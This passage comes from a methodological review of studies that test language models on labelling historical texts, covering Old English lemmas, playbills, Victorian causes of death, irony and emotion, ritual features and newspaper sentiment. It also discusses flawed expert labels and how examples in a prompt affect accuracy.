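The models improved most on the least standard writing. On a letter by a lower-class woman, CLAWS had scored 77% and the best language model in the earlier study 84%, while the top run by Tichý and colleagues scored 96%. This should matter more to social historians than the overall average, because a program that tags gentlemen's writing more accurately than paupers' can create false differences between them. Progress has been quick for other languages too, if the figures are at all comparable. In 2024, Stüssi and Ströbel's *Part-of-Speech Tagging of 16th-Century Latin with GPT* reported an average of 88.99% for their best model, even after fine-tuning it (training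 it further on labelled examples).

In Middle English, the spelling "loues" can stand for loaves or loves, and "lof" for a loaf or a leaf. Tichý and colleagues collected every form that might be "loaf", "man", "meat" or "son" and asked models to choose the right noun, or "other" if the word was something else. Every model except gpt-oss-120b scored above 95%. The best models matched a professor in the field, who scored 99%, while an experienced postgraduate student of Middle English scored 93%. All four nouns are common, so the result may not extend to rarer vocabulary.

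The singular-or-plural task used nouns with ambiguous endings, such as "handa", and the prompt gave the grammatical case. Qwen3.8-27B, which can run on a home computer, scored 61%, a poor result for a choice between two labels. Yet the same model was only about 2.5 points behind the leader on the eighteenth-century letters. A good score on one grammatical task is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will do on another, even in the same language.

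### Checking answers against a dictionary

A lemma is the form under which a dictionary lists a word. The lemma of Old English "com" (came) is "cuman" (to come). Because there are thousands of possible lemmas, a model may output a plausible one that does not exist. Tichý and colleagues therefore had a separate program look up each answer in Bosworth-Toller, a large dictionary of Old English. If the program found no matching headword with the right part of speech, it sent the model up to 30 similar headwords and prompted it to answer again.

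Accuracy rose in all 13 runs with this check, by a median of 6.5 percentage points. Macro F1 rose by 20.5 points, partly because every invented lemma had counted as a separate category. Across 36,998 answers, the check corrected 2,715 wrong ones and made 220 right ones wrong. Some of these new errors probably came from gaps in the dictionary file, which had no entry for "mann" although the expert labels used it. The check also cannot catch a wrong answer that is a real headword.

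A model, a dictionary and a retry procedure therefore together produced the 98.74% accuracy in the table. The model also received the part of speech and some other grammatical information from the existing corpus. A historian who has only a plain transcription should not expect the same accuracy.

Narrowing the choices also works outside linguistics. Rossow et al. (2025) coded occupations and industries from Zambia's labour force survey, where interviewers normally assign four-digit codes in the field. Their program first searched the official classifications for likely codes. A language model, given the codebook and some examples in its prompt, then chose among these codes and did substantially better than the interviewers.

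Researchers can also train a dedicated model to code historical occupations. In *Breaking the HISCO Barrier*, Dahl, Johansen and Vedel (2024) trained one on 15.8 million occupational descriptions that people had already coded, from 29 sources in 13 languages. It assigns codes from HISCO, the standard scheme for historical occupations, with 96% accuracy. A trained model is the obvious first choice when so many coded examples exist, but few schemes have them. Prompting is more useful for categories that a historian has just devised.

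### Names, dates and genres on playbills

Between about 1750 and 1850, British theatres printed playbills that listed each evening's date, plays and performers in a fairly regular layout. *Unlocking 18th- and 19th-century Playbills with AI* (Parker, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o images of 100 bills from Bath, Birmingham and Bristol and compared its output with records the team had made by hand. The bills advertised 240 performances.

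| Information | Correct |
|---|---|
| Date | 100% |
| City | 100% |
| Genre as printed | 98% |
| Title of the play | 93% |
| Printer | 88% |
| Cast list | 81% |
| Name of the theatre | 52% |
| Genre as the researchers would classify it | 44% |

GPT-4o scored poorly on theatre names because it often wrote "Theatre Royal" where the team wanted "Theatre Royal, Bath". It had the city right on every bill, so a researcher could fix most of these errors automatically. The score for cast lists also understates the model's accuracy, because a list with one missing performer was marked entirely wrong.

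Genre is a more serious problem. GPT-4o copied the printed genre almost perfectly but usually repeated it when the team wanted a modern scholar's classification. The two can differ because theatres had good reasons to advertise a tragedy as a melodrama. The law restricted who could stage tragedy and comedy, and melodrama sold tickets. Theatre historians therefore discount the printed label.

The 44% may understate what the model could do. The published prompt specifies "normalized genre labels" and gives examples such as opera and comedy, but it doesn't mention that theatres mislabelled plays or describe how to recognize a disguised tragedy. It also includes repeated instructions not to assume anything missing from the bill. A student with the same instructions might well have copied the printed label too. Parker and colleagues removed the genre category from the prompt and decided to add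 it afterwards.

Danilova and Söderfeldt (2025), in *Classifying Textual Genre in Historical Magazines (1875-1990)*, sorted paragraphs from Swedish and German magazines for people with diabetes by genre. They trained smaller language models on up to 1,182 labelled paragraphs instead of prompting a large one. With the full training set, their best model had an F1 of 0.93 for advertisements but 0.51 for fiction, which the models tended to confuse with non-fiction prose. Both short stories and memoirs in these magazines were often about life with diabetes, and wording alone did not always distinguish them.

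### Old causes of death in a modern classification

Official classifications are supposed to remove this kind of doubt, but most are modern. In *Coding historical causes of death data with Large Language Models*, Pedersen, Islam and colleagues tested three models in November 2023 on about 19,000 deaths registered in Ipswich, Kilmarnock and the Isle of Skye between 1861 and 1901. Two experts had spent at least a decade coding the larger collection these deaths came from. The models had to choose from the more than 14,000 codes in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. For example, "tabes mesenterica" belongs under A18.3, a form of abdominal tuberculosis.

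GPT-4, the best of the three, got the exact code for 58% of deaths. It got only the first three characters right for another 25%, which Pedersen and colleagues also counted as correct, for a total of 83%. In about a third of the remaining errors, their program could not extract a code from the answer, which is more a formatting problem than a gap in medical knowledge.

The models were more accurate on terms still in use than on archaic ones, which included words that have since changed their meaning. GPT-4 was right on 90% of current terms and 75% of archaic ones, and the older GPT-3.5 on 83% and 55%. Typical problem terms were "teething", a common entry for infants at the time, and abbreviations such as "con" for consumption. Unfamiliar words may not fully explain the lower accuracy, because a Victorian diagnosis often has no exact equivalent in ICD-10, and even someone who understands it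 perfectly has to choose the nearest modern code.

How much such errors matter depends on how finely the historian wants to classify causes of death. GPT-4 gave violent deaths the right code only 37% of the time, but most of its wrong codes still referred to violence, so the errors would have little effect on a study that compared only broad groups. For "debility", every wrong code fell outside the group, so using broad groups would not remove those errors.

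A conventional classifier, trained on four-fifths of the deaths and tested on the rest, reached 89%. It had a large advantage because the same common phrases must have appeared many times in both parts. Pedersen and colleagues advised against using language models for this work without further training or a searchable list of codes.

Models have improved a great deal since 2023. *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models* (Coutinho, Correia and colleagues, 2026) reports results on modern certificates that were good enough to suggest using models to produce approximate mortality statistics and first drafts for human coders to correct. However, modern certificates don't contain archaic terms such as tabes mesenterica, so the study can't show whether the gap between archaic and current terms has closed.

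### Categories for whatever is left over

Most classification schemes include a residual category, such as "other", "unknown" or "not elsewhere classified", for cases that fit nowhere else. These can go badly wrong even when the rest of a scheme works well. The clearest evidence comes from recent events. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, asked six models to sort 2,000 descriptions from the Global Terrorism Database, all of events since 2017, into nine types of attack. An event could belong to more than one type. Meher compared the six with three models that had learned from more than 170,000 earlier events in the same database. The table gives F1 for three of the nine types:

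| Model | Bombing | Hijacking | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Three small open models, prompted | 0.48–0.80 | 0.13–0.30 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Three models trained on the database | 0.91–0.96 | 0.43–0.67 | 0.49–0.65 |

Descriptions of bombings usually contain a word like "bomb" or "detonated". "Unknown" has no such vocabulary. Rarity does not explain its scores, because about one label in ten in the full test data was "Unknown", while hijackings were far rarer and Gemini 3 Flash still did well on them. (The sample contained only about ten hijackings, so the exact figure of 0.77 means little.)

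Meher describes the prompt as zero-shot, but the version in the paper's appendix includes five worked examples, none of them labelled "Unknown", and a rule to use "Unknown" if the description is vague or unclear. The rule evidently did not convey what the database's coders meant by the label. Even the best trained model labelled 1,717 of the 4,328 "Unknown" events in the full test data as armed assaults. The descriptions apparently read like armed assaults, and only the coders' past decisions show how they separated the two categories. Unlike the trained models, which had thousands of those decisions to learn from, the prompted models had none.

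The "other" label in the Middle English task worked because it had an exact definition, covering any word that was not a form of "loaf", "man", "meat" or "son". The "unknown" label for type of attack depends on how much evidence a coder wants before naming a type, and coders can differ on that without noticing. A historian who needs a category like "unknown" should state in the codebook how much evidence is enough and include borderline examples.

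Asking a model to flag uncertain cases does not reliably catch its errors. Pedersen and colleagues told their models to return a special code instead of guessing. GPT-4 returned it for only 7% of the deaths it got wrong, and Llama 2 never did.

### Mistakes in the expert labels

At accuracies of 98% or 99%, the remaining disagreements may be due as much to the expert labels as to the model. When Tichý and colleagues examined the Old English lemmas, they found three places where the expert label for "fet" (feet) was "fæt" (a vessel). Some labels offered two alternatives, such as "heofon/heofone" for heaven, so no single answer could match. The best model disagreed with the experts on 36 of 2,846 words, so even a few faulty labels make up a noticeable share of the disagreements.

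In a task on modern grammar using 318 clauses from *Guardian* reports of 1953 and 2023, the best model differed from the expert on six. The researchers then found two mistakes and 15 debatable cases among the expert's labels. Because so many labels were doubtful, a later model that differed on three clauses could not count as better.

In other cases, the model's label differs from the experts' but neither is wrong. The experts normalized "Gayle", a word for prison, to one modern spelling, but "gaol" and "jail" are both correct. Most of the best models' errors on singular and plural involved "to handa", a phrase that expresses possession rather than referring to physical hands. The models' explanations gave formal grounds for reading it as singular. Tichý and colleagues consider this reasoning sound, and accepting it would raise the score from about 98% to over 99%.

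Such corrections need care, because reviewing only the disagreements can only raise the model's score. If a model had also labelled "feet" as a vessel, the two labels would have matched and nobody would have rechecked them. The playbills contain a likely case of the human record and the model both being wrong. For one character in *A Tale of Mystery*, the hand-made record of an 1803 bill has "Hmumtta" and GPT-4o has "Himietta", but an 1833 bill for the same play suggests that the name was Fiametta. In the same cast, the hand-made record has two men playing "Gondrres", while GPT-4o has the more plausible "Gardener". To estimate how many expert labels are wrong, a researcher has to recheck a random sample that includes the agreements.

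Leaving out difficult cases creates a different bias. The six annotators of the diabetes magazines had an average kappa of 0.7, and Danilova and Söderfeldt kept only paragraphs on which at least two of them agreed. This made the labels cleaner, but it also made the test easier than one on the full magazines would have been.

Even if the expert labels were flawless, agreement with them would show only that a model follows the experts' scheme. VARIENG's *POS Tagging the CEECE* explains that CLAWS was chosen to tag the eighteenth-century letters so that researchers could compare them with present-day collections such as the British National Corpus. That is a good reason, but its tags suit modern English. If a construction from 1700 fits none of them, the annotator has to pick the nearest one, and a model that picks the same tag is scored as correct. Similarly, a model that codes "tabes mesenterica"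 as A18.3 agrees with the experts, but this doesn't show that the child had tuberculosis, or that a code based on modern medicine is right for a study of what Victorian doctors believed. The experts had also coded every death in ICD-10h, an extended version for historical records, but those codes were not available online, so the models could not have learned them.

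## Tests on emotion, rhetoric and other interpretive categories

Language models agree with experts much less often on interpretive categories such as irony than on grammar. A coder can use a dictionary to find which word "handa" is a form of, but has to infer whether a sentence from 1660 is ironic from what its writer knew, believed and expected readers to notice. The gap is due partly to the models and partly to the design of the tests.

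### Emotion and irony in seventeenth-century books

The Hopkins paragraph was part of a larger test. Johansen and colleagues randomly selected 200 paragraphs from a part of Early English Books Online that covers the Civil War and the years after it. GPT-5.5 labelled each one for irony and six emotions, including anger, fear and sadness, and the three researchers labelled the same paragraphs by hand.

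Accuracy averaged 0.94 over the six emotions, which means little if most of them were rare. F1 was only 0.69 overall and was lowest for irony, at 0.60.

Even the macro F1 of 0.60 overstates how well the model detected irony, because half the weight goes to paragraphs without irony. A rule that never found any irony would score a little under 0.50. If the model's F1 was 0.95 for the paragraphs without irony, it was only 0.25 for the ironic ones. The scores convert to a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.20 for irony and 0.38 overall, far below the 0.667 required for even tentative conclusions.

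Besides the Hopkins paragraph, Johansen and colleagues reread one other passage on which they and the model had disagreed. It comes from a letter that Thomas Forde, a royalist with ties to the London book trade, wrote in the late 1650s and published in 1660. Forde says that the men who wanted Charles I dead "have seen cause enough to wish him alive again" and are now ready to engrave *Utinam viveres* on the statue of the king that they had thrown down. GPT-5.5 labelled the passage angry and sad, while the researchers labelled it sad and ironic.

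The irony is that Forde has republicans address a dead king with a Latin slogan against monarchy. The Latin means "if only you were living". According to the Roman biographer Suetonius, people wrote it on a statue of Lucius Brutus, who had driven out Rome's kings, to complain that Julius Caesar was making himself king.

The passage mentions Brutus and his statue, and the model's training data almost certainly includes Suetonius. The model may have failed to connect the two, or it may have applied a narrower idea of irony than the researchers did. Some historians would call Forde's line an allusion. The rereading supports irony well but gives no reason to rule out anger, which a royalist might well feel towards people who threw down the king's statue "with contempt".

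Johansen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no prior proof that their labels were better than the model's. For both rereadings, they also had context that the model lacked. Two passages can't show who was right in the other disagreements, and the researchers don't report how often they agreed with one another. That figure would matter most for irony, where the model's alpha of 0.20 would look much less like a failure if three historians reached only 0.30 among themselves.

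Political opinion may sometimes be easier to code. Johansen and colleagues cite Giommoni, Loumeau and Tabellini (2026), who used a language model to measure political sentiment in parliamentary speeches from the French Revolution. The model's accuracy against human annotators ranged from 0.677 to 0.952. The lower figure could be good or bad, depending on how common each label was.

### The same sentences in older styles

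A seventeenth-century pamphlet differs from a modern text in subject, genre and style. To isolate the effect of style, Johansen and colleagues took 200 modern texts that already had a label for one of the six emotions and had GPT-5.4-mini rewrite them in the English of several earlier periods. A separate classifier, already trained to recognize emotions, then labelled every version. It was a form of BERT, an older and much smaller type of language model.

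The model had an accuracy of 0.82 and a macro F1 of 0.67 on the original texts. Both scores fell as the rewritten versions became more archaic. The subject matter stayed the same, so the rewriting must have caused the decline.

But the old style may not be the only reason. A model might turn a plainly angry modern sentence into a merely formal one, and then a careful human reader could miss the anger too. Johansen and colleagues regard the test as conservative because imitation archaic prose is probably easier for a modern model than real archaic prose. This is true only if the rewritten texts still express the same emotions, which could easily have been checked by asking people to label a sample.

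The exercise also can't show how much accuracy a large language model would lose, because the researchers used BERT. They chose it because it did better on the original texts than GPT-5.4, which had an accuracy of only 0.59 and an F1 of 0.50. That comparison, reported in a footnote, may be the more important result. GPT-5.4 is a recent large model and the texts were modern, yet it disagreed with about two labels in five, so old language can't be the only reason models do poorly on emotion.

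Old spelling seems to do little harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, annotated the original and a modernized version of a small collection of Early Modern witness depositions for epistemic stance, which is how speakers signal how certain a statement is. The original spelling did not significantly impair its annotations. Its agreement with human annotators was moderate, and its annotations were less satisfactory than theirs. Stance often has visible markers, such as "I think" or "certainly", so annotating it is closer to grammatical annotation than judging irony is.

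### Rituals in ethnographic writing

The broadest test of interpretive coding used ethnographies, the accounts that anthropologists and earlier observers wrote of other societies. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 121 features of rituals, using 567 descriptions from 73 cultures. The median description was about 650 words long, and the longest was almost 9,000. Six models received the description. The seventh, Perplexity Sonar, received only the ritual's name, the culture and the source details, but could search the web.

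On the main set of 115 features, mean F1 ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 depending on the model and the prompt, with DeepSeek V3.1 scoring highest. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 0.02, because most features are absent from most rituals. The models therefore extracted some real information, but much too unreliably to replace a coder.

The best models had an F1 above 0.60 for the function of a ritual, such as a funeral or an initiation, and for movements and sounds such as dancing and singing. Ethnographers usually state these outright. F1 was below 0.30 for psychological discomfort, level of arousal and ritual form. A description may report that initiates stood all night in cold water, but the coder has to decide how distressed they were. These scores come from the same collection of texts, so differences in spelling, transcription or period are unlikely to explain the gap.

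The answer scales probably explain some of the difference. Dancing is either present or absent, while arousal is rated from 0 to 5, and a model that answers 3 when the expert chose 4 is counted as wrong. The models would score higher on a measure that gave partial credit for near misses.

Goodall and colleagues used regression to separate some of the influences on error. They looked at features that the expert had marked as present, about 16% of the total, separately from those marked as absent:

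| | Recognizing a feature that is present | Rejecting a feature that is absent |
|---|---|---|
| More than two possible answers | Odds of a correct label 90% lower | Odds about four times as high |
| Longer text (by one standard deviation) | Odds 8% higher | Odds 42% lower |

If a model had a 50% chance of recognizing a yes-or-no feature, lowering the odds by 90% would reduce that chance to about 9%. When there are several possible answers, the model has to notice the feature and also choose the right degree. But when the feature is absent, the right answer is usually zero, and Goodall and colleagues suspect that models often got these cases right by defaulting to zero.

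F1 was lower for longer texts. A longer text contains more evidence of the features that are present, but also more passages that resemble absent ones. Because absent features outnumber present ones by more than five to one, the extra false positives outweigh the extra correct detections. Neither the reading difficulty of a text nor the variety of its vocabulary made a measurable difference.

F1 was also lower for features with longer descriptions in the prompt. Researchers tend to write long definitions for concepts that are hard to define, so the lower scores may reflect the difficulty of the concept and are a poor reason to shorten a codebook.

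One expert coded all but two of the 115 features, so there is no way to tell how often another expert would have agreed. Six other features, which record whether people sang, danced, marched and so on in unison, had two coders for each ritual. These coders agreed almost perfectly on singing (kappa 0.92) and poorly on generic movement (0.25). They rarely recorded a feature that was absent, but they missed about half of those present. If the single coder of the main set was equally cautious, some of the models' apparent false positives were correct.

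Models did better on the features that people agreed about, and Goodall and colleagues conclude that human agreement sets an approximate ceiling on model performance. This is plausible, but it rests on only six features and on a comparison between two different measures. For dancing in unison, the human coders had a kappa of 0.79 and the best model an F1 of 0.79, which they treat as a tie. For a yes-or-no label, kappa can never be higher than the F1 for "yes", and it is usually lower. If people danced in unison in 15% of the rituals and the model reported it equally often, an F1 of 0.79 would correspond to a kappa of about 0.75. The model therefore probably came close to the human coders but didn't quite match them. For singing, where the best F1 was 0.75, the gap between the model and the coders is larger than the difference between the reported F1 and kappa.

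These scores may be lower than a well-prepared project could achieve. The prompts defined each feature but gave no worked examples, two of the seven models had only three or four billion parameters, and the study predates GPT-5.5. Goodall and colleagues still recommend keeping human coders for anything that requires interpretation and using models only for concrete yes-or-no features the text describes explicitly.

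### Attitudes towards nations in Slovene newspapers

*Benchmarking LLMs for Aspect-Based Sentiment Classification in Slovene Historical Periodicals* (Munda, Dobranić and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, all small enough to download and run locally, on classifying newspapers' attitudes towards nationalities and regional groups as positive, neutral or negative. The text came from three newspapers published before 1915, and OCR software had often garbled it. Each model received the sentence that mentioned the group and two sentences on either side, and had to judge the attitude towards the group regardless of how pleasant or unpleasant the events were.

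GaMS3, a model with extra training in Slovene, had the highest accuracy, 0.693. Gemma 3, a general model of the same size, had the highest macro F1, 0.555. The annotators, all trained linguists, had labelled 287 of the 371 mentions neutral, so labelling every mention neutral would give an accuracy of 0.77, higher than any model's. It would give a macro F1 of only 0.29, because it would miss every mention that expressed an opinion.

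The published precision and recall for GaMS3 are enough to reconstruct how often it used each label:

| Label | Mentions labelled by annotators | Mentions labelled by GaMS3 | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 40 | 30 | 12 |
| Neutral | 287 | 247 | 212 |
| Negative | 44 | 94 | 33 |

Cohen's kappa for these labels is 0.31. GaMS3 found three quarters of the negative mentions, but it labelled a quarter of all mentions negative, compared with the annotators' 12%. A historian who relied on its labels would therefore overestimate how many mentions were hostile.

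GaMS3 was especially bad at recognizing praise for people named with a noun, such as "Germans". It found two of 20 of these positive mentions, compared with ten of 20 when the word was an adjective, as in "German army". This is possibly because nouns tend to name the people who act and suffer in a news story, so the model may mislabel a grim event as a hostile attitude. GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake when it labelled the Hopkins paragraph sad.

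Munda and colleagues then applied GaMS3 to 2.65 million mentions. The newspapers appeared hostile to Germans, which fits the nationalist conflicts of the time. The researchers were surprised that two of the newspapers also appeared hostile to Czechs, because Slovene society was largely sympathetic to Czechs. They suggest that reports of conflict between Germans and Czechs in Bohemia may explain the result. If so, the model was probably labelling the conflict instead of the newspapers' opinion of the Czechs, as one would expect from its excess of negative labels in the test.

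In *Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs*, Dobranić, Munda and colleagues (2026) used the same test and warned that totals for groups of people may undercount praise more than criticism. When they read a selection of passages themselves, they found obituaries that warmly praised Croatian patriots. Close reading can show that praise exists, but not how much of it the model missed.

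The human labels in this test are also hard to judge, because only one annotator read each mention. The researchers removed 29 of the original 400 mentions because processing errors kept the annotators from determining their sentiment. The full newspapers also contain such errors, so the model may be less accurate on them than in the test.

Sentiment tests without a neutral category tend to produce much higher scores. Klähn, Borst-Graetz and Burghardt (2025), in *From dictionaries to LLMs*, compared methods on eleven German datasets, four of them historical or literary. With no training on the task, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, averaged about 97% of the best scores in earlier research. But several of the datasets had only positive and negative labels, which are opposites and so easier to tell apart. Klähn and colleagues point out that datasets define "neutral" inconsistently, and that it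 can mean either no opinion or a mixture of opinions.

Their historical datasets also varied in quality. Every model did poorly on 270 sentences from German novels, labelled by crowd workers, and Klähn and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the labels. On 772 sentences from a Berlin stock exchange newspaper of 1872 to 1930, labelled by a specialist, an earlier model trained on that material still outperformed all the prompted models. This suggests that the specialist's labels followed a consistent pattern, which a model could learn from examples but not from a short prompt.

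Cherukuri, Moses and Sakata (2025) got a more favourable result in *Large Language Models for Oral History Understanding*, where they tested models on sentiment and subject labels for interviews. They judged the best prompts good enough to label 92,191 sentences from 1,002 interviews. People in oral histories mostly talk about their own lives, so it may be easier to tell whose feelings a sentence expresses than in a newspaper or polemical pamphlet.

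### Familiar categories and newly defined ones

An older comparison helps to explain why a short prompt works for some concepts and not for others. Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics*, tested GPT-4o and two other models on ten tasks, mostly from literary and cultural history. Each prompt contained a description of the task and ten examples. The researchers also trained other models on labelled texts, from about 200 for some tasks to more than 4,000 for others. The table gives the accuracy for eight of the ten tasks:

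| Task | Always the most common label | Best prompted model | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of folktale (70 types) | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Whether a text treats a machine as alive | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Genre of fiction | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Stream of consciousness or realist prose | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Emotion of a fictional character | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| "Technological strangeness" | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
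| Haiku or another kind of poem | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Story recalled, retold or imagined | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

Bamman and colleagues concluded that prompted models can compete with trained ones on widely known concepts, but fall behind on those that researchers have newly defined. One such new concept is "technological strangeness", a label for sentences in science fiction that introduce or describe new technology. A model's training data includes many discussions of westerns and detective stories, but probably very few of technological strangeness.

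Haiku do not fit this explanation, because the concept is not new and the best prompted model was still 18 points behind. A familiar name may not help much if the researchers define the category in an unfamiliar way. Whether a story is recalled, retold or imagined is a special case. The label records how the writer produced the story, and no annotator assigned it by reading, so people might do badly on that task too.

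Emotion was difficult for every model, whether trained or only prompted. Bamman and colleagues count it among the familiar concepts, and the prompted models came close to the trained ones, but only because both scored so low. Familiarity is therefore a better explanation of when training helps than of why emotion is difficult.

All of these models are now out of date, and current ones would probably score higher. But training on a project's own decisions still had a clear advantage in the 2026 test on terrorist attacks, where prompted models recognized bombings but could not reproduce the database's use of "Unknown".

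### Why interpretive categories score lower

The ritual study is the best evidence that inference itself is a problem, since the models did much better on features the ethnographers stated than on those the coder had to infer. But the inferred features also often had more possible answers, and some may have been rarer. Both differences lower scores for any kind of category, as rarity did for grammatical tags in the eighteenth-century letters.

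The models' errors may have less to do with old language than with how people argued and joked at the time. GPT-5.4 had trouble with emotions in modern texts, and models can tag the grammar of an eighteenth-century letter very well. A reader who can modernize every word of Forde's letter will still miss the irony if they do not recognize the slogan, and a reader who does not know how polemicists answered objections may misread Hopkins.

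Some of the shortfall may come from the human labels. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), trainee linguists, a trained linguist and several models labelled evaluative language in TED talks. The models agreed best with the trained linguist, while the trainees did not reach high agreement. The models would have looked worse if the trainees had provided the only reference labels. Most of the studies in this section had one label per text and did not measure how consistent the labels were, so their scores combine the model's mistakes with the coder's.

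Johansen and colleagues emphasize missing context, which would also be the easiest explanation to test. Hopkins's pamphlet is short enough to fit in a single prompt, so GPT-5.5 could label the same paragraph once on its own and once with the full pamphlet. If it changed its answer from sadness to anger, the way the researchers divided the text would be more to blame than the model's ability to interpret it.

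## Experiments that vary the prompt, the model and the run

The proposed test of GPT-5.5 with and without Hopkins's full pamphlet follows a common design. The researcher keeps the texts and the expert labels fixed, changes one part of the procedure and compares the two resulting sets of labels. Because the texts are the same, easier material cannot explain a difference in scores.

A comparison of two versions of a prompt depends on the texts that only one version labels correctly. Suppose a revised prompt raises the number of correct labels on 500 paragraphs from 448 to 458. If it corrected ten labels and introduced no errors, luck is a poor explanation, because two equally good prompts would produce a result this lopsided about twice in a thousand trials. If it corrected 60 labels and introduced 50 errors, the gain is the same, but equally good prompts would differ by at least ten labels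 in more than a third of trials. McNemar's test calculates these probabilities. Many studies report only the totals, so readers can't run the test themselves.

### What one example adds

The smallest useful change to a zero-shot prompt is to add one solved example. The example can show what form the answer should take. gpt-oss-120b scored 32% on Tudor spelling because it wrote "no_change" where the modern word belonged, and one correct answer in the prompt might have prevented most of the errors. An example can also show where a boundary lies, as the sentence about the tax does in the one-shot prompt for the Hopkins paragraph.

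But the only example in that prompt is answered "no", which may make the model more likely to answer "no" itself. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) describes two such tendencies. Majority-label bias favours the label that occurs most often among the examples, and recency bias favours the labels that come last. With only one example, both biases favour "no".

Models can also pick up features of the examples that have nothing to do with the category. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) cites earlier work in which models copied wording from the examples, and examines bias from the length of the example texts. A historian who illustrates irony with three long paragraphs and its absence with three short ones could accidentally introduce this bias.

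Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test in *From Copying to Composition* in which a nearby example pointed to one answer and the rule in the prompt to another. Of 17 models, about a third preferred the copied answer, a few showed no clear preference and the rest preferred the rule's answer. The models that followed the rule were also more accurate. Examples in a real codebook seldom contradict its rules this directly, so the test doesn't show how often copying causes errors in historical labels.

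### How many examples to give

The largest comparison on historical sources concerns names. Zhang and Colavizza (2025), in *Named Entity Recognition of Historical Text via Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-V3 to find people, places and other named things in 13 collections from the eighteenth to the twentieth century, in five languages. They chose the examples at random, by shared vocabulary or by similarity of meaning. The table gives the average F1, counting a name as correct only if the model marked exactly the right words and gave them the right type:

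| Examples in the prompt | Random | Shared vocabulary | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.434 | 0.434 |
| One | 0.554 | 0.561 | 0.559 |
| Three | 0.542 | 0.547 | 0.545 |
| Five | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0.531 |

One example worked much better than none, and adding more tended to make the results slightly worse. How the researchers chose the single example made no significant difference.

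One random example raised F1 by 0.34 on average in the three collections of scholarly commentaries on classical literature, but by only 0.06 in the ten newspaper collections. The commentaries use unusual categories, such as "scope", which includes "Vol. IV" in a reference to a journal. The zero-shot prompt listed the category names without defining them, so neither a model nor a person could have known what "scope" meant. The example supplied information that a codebook would normally give.

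Going from one random example to five lowered F1 in all ten newspaper collections, by about 0.03 on average, but raised it in two of the three commentaries. Zhang and Colavizza suspect that the drop occurred because the prompts became too long, since each example was an entire article, but they did not test shorter examples.

Hiltmann, Dröge and colleagues (2025), in *NER4all or Context is All You Need*, started from a much fuller prompt. They had GPT-4o mark people, organizations and places on 25 pages of a 1921 Baedeker guide to Berlin. In the prompt, they described the book and its period and specified how to label doubtful cases, such as whether a restaurant is a place or an organization. With the German version of this prompt and no examples, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.87. Its F1 was between 0.84 and 0.86 with one to eight examples, 0.88 with 16, and 0.89 with 32.

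Most of the final gain was in recall, which rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Higher recall is useful to a historian who plans to check every name by hand, but someone has to annotate the 32 excerpts first. The threshold of 16 is uncertain because Hiltmann and colleagues drew only one random selection from the same 32 excerpts for each smaller number. An unlucky draw could explain why four examples did worse than none.

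The two studies fit together if examples help most when the instructions explain least. Cherukuri and colleagues' work on oral history interviews contains a direct test of this idea. In one set of experiments with ChatGPT, Cherukuri and colleagues used three prompts of increasing detail, each with and without examples:

| Prompt | F1 without examples | F1 with examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
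| Structured | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Comprehensive | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

Each improvement in the instructions roughly halved the value of the examples. The best result still used both.

Adding more examples to a prompt that already contains a good one may improve scores very little. In *Finding the Plea*, Lindqvist, Pettersson and Nivre (2025) tested six models on 100 English and 100 Swedish petitions from the eighteenth century, asking them to mark the greeting, the request and the closing phrases. F1 scores with one and three examples can be compared in 36 cases, one for each combination of model, language and section, with the instructions otherwise the same and in the language of the petition. With three examples, the score rose in 17 cases, fell in 17 and stayed the same in two. Some changes were large. On the closing phrases of the English petitions, the small model LLaMA 8B gained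 17 points, while Mistral 7B lost nearly 15.

Many examples can help when there are many rare categories. Tichý and colleagues compared two prompts for tagging the eighteenth-century letters, one containing the complete guide to the CLAWS7 tags and the other containing a set of letters that experts had tagged. Macro F1 was about 10% better with the tagged letters, while accuracy was roughly the same.

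That combination can easily occur when a scheme has 139 tags. If 14 tags occur once each and the model goes from missing them all to getting them all right, macro F1 rises by ten points, but accuracy rises by only a quarter of a point because those tags cover 14 of the 5,681 words in the test.

### Marking passages and classifying whole texts

In the tests on names and petitions, models had to mark passages, or spans, within a text. In the test on letters, the model only had to label one marked word at a time. Cherukuri and colleagues classified whole sentences. Deciding whether a pamphlet is angry also means classifying a whole text, so the results on spans may not apply to a historian doing that.

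One reason is that a single example holds more information in some tasks than in others. An annotated newspaper article can contain dozens of names and hundreds of words that the annotator left unmarked, while a paragraph labelled "angry" shows only one decision. The one-shot prompt in the study of names is therefore more like a few-shot prompt for anger than a one-shot prompt, and its results don't show that a historian should give only one example of anger.

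Models can also fail in more ways on span tasks, because they have to find the passage, reproduce it without altering the spelling and mark where it starts and ends. In *CzechTopic* (2026), which tested how well models located passages on given topics in historical Czech documents, the method of marking a passage changed F1 by about 0.10, while adding examples changed it by 0.01. A yes-or-no answer doesn't require marking a passage, though a model can still return it in an unusable form.

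In the study of names, however, an example mostly helped the model find names it had missed and give names the right type, rather than correct their boundaries. When Zhang and Colavizza accepted any overlap with the right name, one random example still raised F1 by 0.105, compared with 0.120 under the strict rule. An example might similarly help a model label a whole text, by showing what counts as a case.

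### Changing the wording

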